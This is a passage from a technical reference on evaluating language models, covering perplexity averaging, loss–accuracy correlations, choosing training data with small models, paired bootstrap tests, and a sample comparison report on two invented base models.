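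Such extremes make the method of averaging important. Suppose a model has a perplexity of 15 on each of six domains and 391,171 on a seventh. The average of the seven perplexities is about 55,900, while the exponential of the average loss is 64. Neither number describes the model well, so evaluators should report each domain separately. An evaluator who needs an average should average the losses or bits per byte.

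Magnusson and colleagues then compared how the six models ranked by perplexity on each source with how they ranked by accuracy on eight benchmarks. Some of the Spearman correlations are below. A negative value means that models with lower perplexity tended to have higher accuracy.

| Perplexity on | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag | BoolQ | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 0.38 | −0.77 | 0.60 | −0.03 |
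| WikiText-103 | −0.67 | 0.83 | 0.09 | −0.61 |
| RefinedWeb | −0.55 | −0.14 | 0.94 | −0.26 |
| RedPajama | −0.52 | 0.94 | −0.20 | −0.46 |

No source predicted all eight benchmarks. C4 predicted HellaSwag well and ARC-Challenge badly, while WikiText-103 did the reverse. This fits Kim and colleagues' later results with larger models.

On its own, though, the table is weak evidence. With six models, a Spearman correlation needs a magnitude of about 0.89 to be significant at the 95% level. Only two of the 128 correlations reach that, and chance alone would produce about four. The accuracy rankings were also unstable. When Magnusson and colleagues ranked the six models by the same benchmark at two neighbouring checkpoints, the correlation between the two rankings averaged only 0.513. If the difference between neighbouring checkpoints is pure noise, even a perfect measure of ability would correlate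 with one checkpoint's accuracy ranking at only about 0.72 (√0.513). Magnusson and colleagues warn against reading much into the correlations.

### Small models and the choice of training data

Developers often choose the training data for a large model by comparing small ones, which may score little better than guessing. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested which measurements on small models best predict the better training set. They trained 1,050 models, using 25 training sets, 14 model sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and three random seeds. For each of the 300 pairs of training sets, the better set was the one that gave the 1-billion-parameter models higher average accuracy on ten benchmarks. "Decision accuracy" is the share of pairs for which a measurement on the small models identifies the same set as better.

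Ranking the collections by the accuracy of models with 150 million parameters picked the right winner in about 80% of pairs. Eight methods of extrapolating from several sizes did no better for the same amount of computation. At small sizes, the average probability of the correct answer usually predicted the winner at least as well as accuracy did. The improvement was largest on the programming benchmarks HumanEval and MBPP, where the share of pairs ranked correctly rose from about chance to 80%. Accuracy tended to become the better predictor once the smaller models used nearly as much computation as the large ones.

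The summed probability of all the options, right and wrong, predicted the winner about as well as the probability of the correct one. High probability on wrong answers can't reflect knowledge, so some of the signal must come from familiarity with the subject or the style of the questions. Schaeffer and Koyejo call this part of the score the format term. An evaluator should therefore report both the full likelihood of the correct answer, which helps predict how a training set will do at a larger size, and its likelihood among the options, which is closer to what accuracy measures.

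*Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) reports even larger gains from replacing accuracy with the bits per byte of the correct answer. Decision accuracy from 150-million to 1-billion-parameter models rose for 90% of 30 benchmarks, for example from 74.3% to 95.3% on HellaSwag and from 51.0% to 90.0% on a set of competition mathematics problems. But the paper's formula applies the same measure to both model sizes, so the gains show that likelihood ranks training sets consistently as models grow, not that it predicts the larger models' accuracy. In *DataDecide*, small models predicted results on two mathematics benchmarks well only when the researchers also judged the large models by likelihood.

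Neither study used loss on C4 or WikiText as the small-scale measure, so neither can say how it would have compared.

### How to compare two models

Tokens from the same document are not independent, because a model that misjudges the subject or style on the first page will probably keep doing so. The evaluator should therefore treat the document as the unit. A paired bootstrap does this and also makes use of the fact that both models read the same text:

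1. Record the total loss in bits of each model on every document, and the length of the document in bytes.
2. Draw as many documents as there are in the test set, at random and with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
3. For the drawn documents, divide each model's total bits by the total bytes, and subtract one result from the other.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the differences is the confidence interval.

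Here are five invented documents.

| Document | Bytes | Model A, bits | Model B, bits | Gap in bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 700 | 720 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 2,000 | 1,300 | 1,280 | −0.01 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 800 | 860 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 4,000 | 2,400 | 2,440 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 2,000 | 1,400 | 1,420 | 0.01 |
| All | 10,000 | 6,600 | 6,720 | 0.012 |

If a draw picks documents 2, 2, 3, 5 and 1, the gap between the models is 0.0075, and if it picks 2, 2, 2, 4 and 5, the gap is zero. Pairing helps because documents differ much more than the models do. A's loss ranges from 0.60 to 0.80 bits per byte across the five documents, while the gap ranges only from −0.01 to 0.06. If an evaluator drew separate documents for each model, the differences between documents would obscure the gap. A real test needs hundreds of documents, and a million tokens of books may contain only a few dozen.

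The same reasoning applies to benchmark questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends publishing the difference between two models on the same questions, with its standard error. When several questions share a passage, the standard error should be calculated with passages, rather than questions, as the independent samples. On DROP, a reading benchmark with many questions per passage, the correct standard error for one Anthropic model was 1.34 points, but treating the questions as independent gave 0.44. Such errors seem to be common. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), other researchers found that the standard errors from typical evaluation software are 40% to 60% too small.

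*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) is free software that offers resampling by group, paired tests and a correction for multiple comparisons. To demonstrate it, Chandrahas reanalysed published MMLU scores for nine models and found that three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant, even with 14,042 questions. Only the average scores were public, so Chandrahas could not use a paired test, which might have separated some of those neighbours.

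With more than two models, the evaluator can also report how well the loss and accuracy rankings agree. Kendall's tau is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number of rank reversals, divided by the number of pairs. Decision accuracy is the same quantity on another scale, so 80% corresponds to a tau of 0.6. The eight pruned models at the start of this reference had 19 pairs in the same order, eight reversals and one tie, which gives

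(19 − 8) ÷ 28 = 0.39

Kendall's tau must reach about 0.64 to be significant at the 95% level with eight models, and about 0.33 with 20. So those eight models don't establish a positive or negative relation between perplexity and accuracy.

Tau also needs an interval. The evaluator can draw new samples of documents and questions, rebuild both rankings each time and record the spread of tau. This spread measures the uncertainty for these particular models but not the effect of choosing different ones, which can be larger. For example, the two rankings agreed only weakly on the six largest of Huang and colleagues' models.

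### A sample report

Heron and Kestrel are two invented base models with 8 billion parameters each. Heron trained mostly on web pages, and Kestrel mostly on textbooks and scientific papers. Their developers released both before October 2026. The evaluator describes the tests as follows:

- Loss: each document alone, with a start token, in windows of about 16,000 bytes that overlap by half. Setting the window in bytes gives both models the same amount of text.
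- Overlap: a search of both training sets for runs of 50 tokens from the test text. Matches turned up in 0.9% of the C4 documents for Heron and 0.6% for Kestrel. Leaving those documents out changed the gap by less than 0.001 bits per byte.
- Accuracy: zero-shot, choosing the option with the highest log-probability per byte.

| Test text | Documents | Heron, bits per byte | Kestrel, bits per byte | Kestrel minus Heron (95% interval) |
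|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 validation pages, April 2019 | 2,000 | 0.640 | 0.655 | +0.015 (0.011 to 0.019) |
| WikiText-2 test articles, 2016 | 60 | 0.590 | 0.598 | +0.008 (−0.004 to 0.020) |
| Web pages, October to November 2026 | 1,500 | 0.662 | 0.671 | +0.009 (0.004 to 0.014) |
| Scientific papers, October to November 2026 | 500 | 0.615 | 0.588 | −0.027 (−0.034 to −0.020) |

| Benchmark | Questions | Heron (standard error) | Kestrel (standard error) | Kestrel minus Heron, in points (95% interval) | Same gap with lettered options |
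|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 78.4% (0.4) | 77.2% (0.4) | −1.2 (−1.9 to −0.5) | −0.9 (−1.6 to −0.2) |
| ARC-Easy | 2,376 | 76.0% (0.9) | 79.4% (0.8) | +3.4 (1.9 to 4.9) | +2.5 (1.0 to 4.0) |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,172 | 50.3% (1.5) | 55.3% (1.5) | +5.0 (2.4 to 7.6) | +3.2 (0.6 to 5.8) |
| Expert science, four options | 1,000 | 26.1% (1.4) | 26.9% (1.4) | +0.8 (−2.6 to 4.2) | −0.4 (−3.8 to 3.0) |
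| Mean | | 57.7% (0.6) | 59.7% (0.6) | +2.0 (0.9 to 3.1) | +1.1 (0.0 to 2.2) |

Heron ranks first on C4 and Kestrel ranks first on average accuracy, and neither gap looks like noise. Raw perplexity would have exaggerated Heron's lead. If Heron's tokens average 4.3 bytes and Kestrel's 4.5, their perplexities on C4 are 6.7 and 7.7, a gap of 14%. Only about 5 points of that gap come from better prediction, and the rest comes from Heron's shorter tokens.

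The evaluator can conclude that Heron predicts general web pages better, while Kestrel predicts scientific papers better and answers more school science questions correctly with either prompt format. Memorized test text is an unlikely cause of Heron's lead on web pages, since Heron also leads on the new ones. Its lead is smaller there, which might mean that C4 overstates Heron's advantage, but the 0.006 difference between the two leads could be due to chance.

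On the expert questions, both models score close to the 25% expected from guessing, so accuracy can't distinguish them. Suppose the average log loss on the correct answer, with probabilities normalized over the four options, is 1.99 bits for Heron and 1.93 for Kestrel, with an interval of 0.03 to 0.09 for the gap. Guessing evenly would give 2 bits. Kestrel's predictions are then slightly better, although not enough for it to answer noticeably more questions correctly.

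These tables don't show that either model is better overall. Kestrel leads on average mainly because two of the four benchmarks are school science tests, and Heron could lead on a set with more questions like HellaSwag's. The tables also don't show which model will be better after post-training, or that training content caused the disagreement. Testing that cause would require two models that differ only in their training data.

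### Objections to a longer report

Once fresh text is public, the next generation of models may train on it, so the evaluator has to collect more and score the older models again. Scoring takes little computing power, and Ivanov did it with nine new datasets for 19 models, but it only works while the older models remain available. Fresh web text may also favor some models. Visokay and colleagues estimate that about a quarter of new web pages contain AI text, which may be easier to predict for models from the company whose product wrote it. Keeping a fixed corpus alongside the fresh one at least preserves a link to older results.

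A private test set avoids the expiry problem, but outsiders can't check it, as the dispute over OpenAI's code showed. One solution is for a third party to hold the text. The US standards agency began a programme of this kind in August 2026, with blind data in a sealed environment (Bordoloi, 2026, *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment*). It starts with models that analyse images, so it doesn't yet cover perplexity on text. A developer could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its private text when it reports a result, and release the text later. Outsiders could then confirm that the text hadn't changed, though by then it would be of little use for testing new models.

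The most serious objection to a long report is that it gives its author more numbers to choose from. If two equally good models are compared on 20 independent tests at the 95% level, the chance of at least one false difference is 64%. With Paloma's 546 domains, almost any developer could find some on which its model comes first. A correction for multiple comparisons helps only if the author counts every comparison, including those left out of the announcement. It is better to name the main comparison before running the tests and publish the whole table afterwards. *Olmo 3* describes a related safeguard. Its developers worked with 43 benchmark tasks and set aside four other benchmarks so that they could not tune the model to them. For a later model, *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) states that its developers did not run the held-out benchmarks before release.

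### When one figure is enough

For checkpoints of a single training run, one loss figure on held-out text is usually enough. Every checkpoint has the same tokenizer, test text, window and training mixture, so most of the errors in the first table cancel. Loss can also be a better guide than accuracy. Heineman and colleagues found that accuracy on ARC-Challenge varied over a 1.7-point range across the last 30 checkpoints of 1-billion-parameter models, so choosing the checkpoint with the best accuracy would mostly reflect noise.

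The same applies to small changes in training settings. Qin and colleagues tried four learning rates and five strengths of weight decay (a penalty on large weights), and kept the combination with the lowest loss on held-out documents. This was reasonable because the architecture and source corpus stayed the same and they checked that lower loss also meant better benchmark results. Choosing settings this way fails if the training mixture changes partway through the run, or if the developer cares about inputs unlike the test text, such as the 128-bit strings in Veličković and colleagues' experiment.

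One perplexity figure is also enough to rank two base models when the gap between them is at least 0.04 bits per character, judging by the scatter among Huang and colleagues' models. The FLAP and Wanda versions showed that it isn't enough to rank compressed copies of one model.
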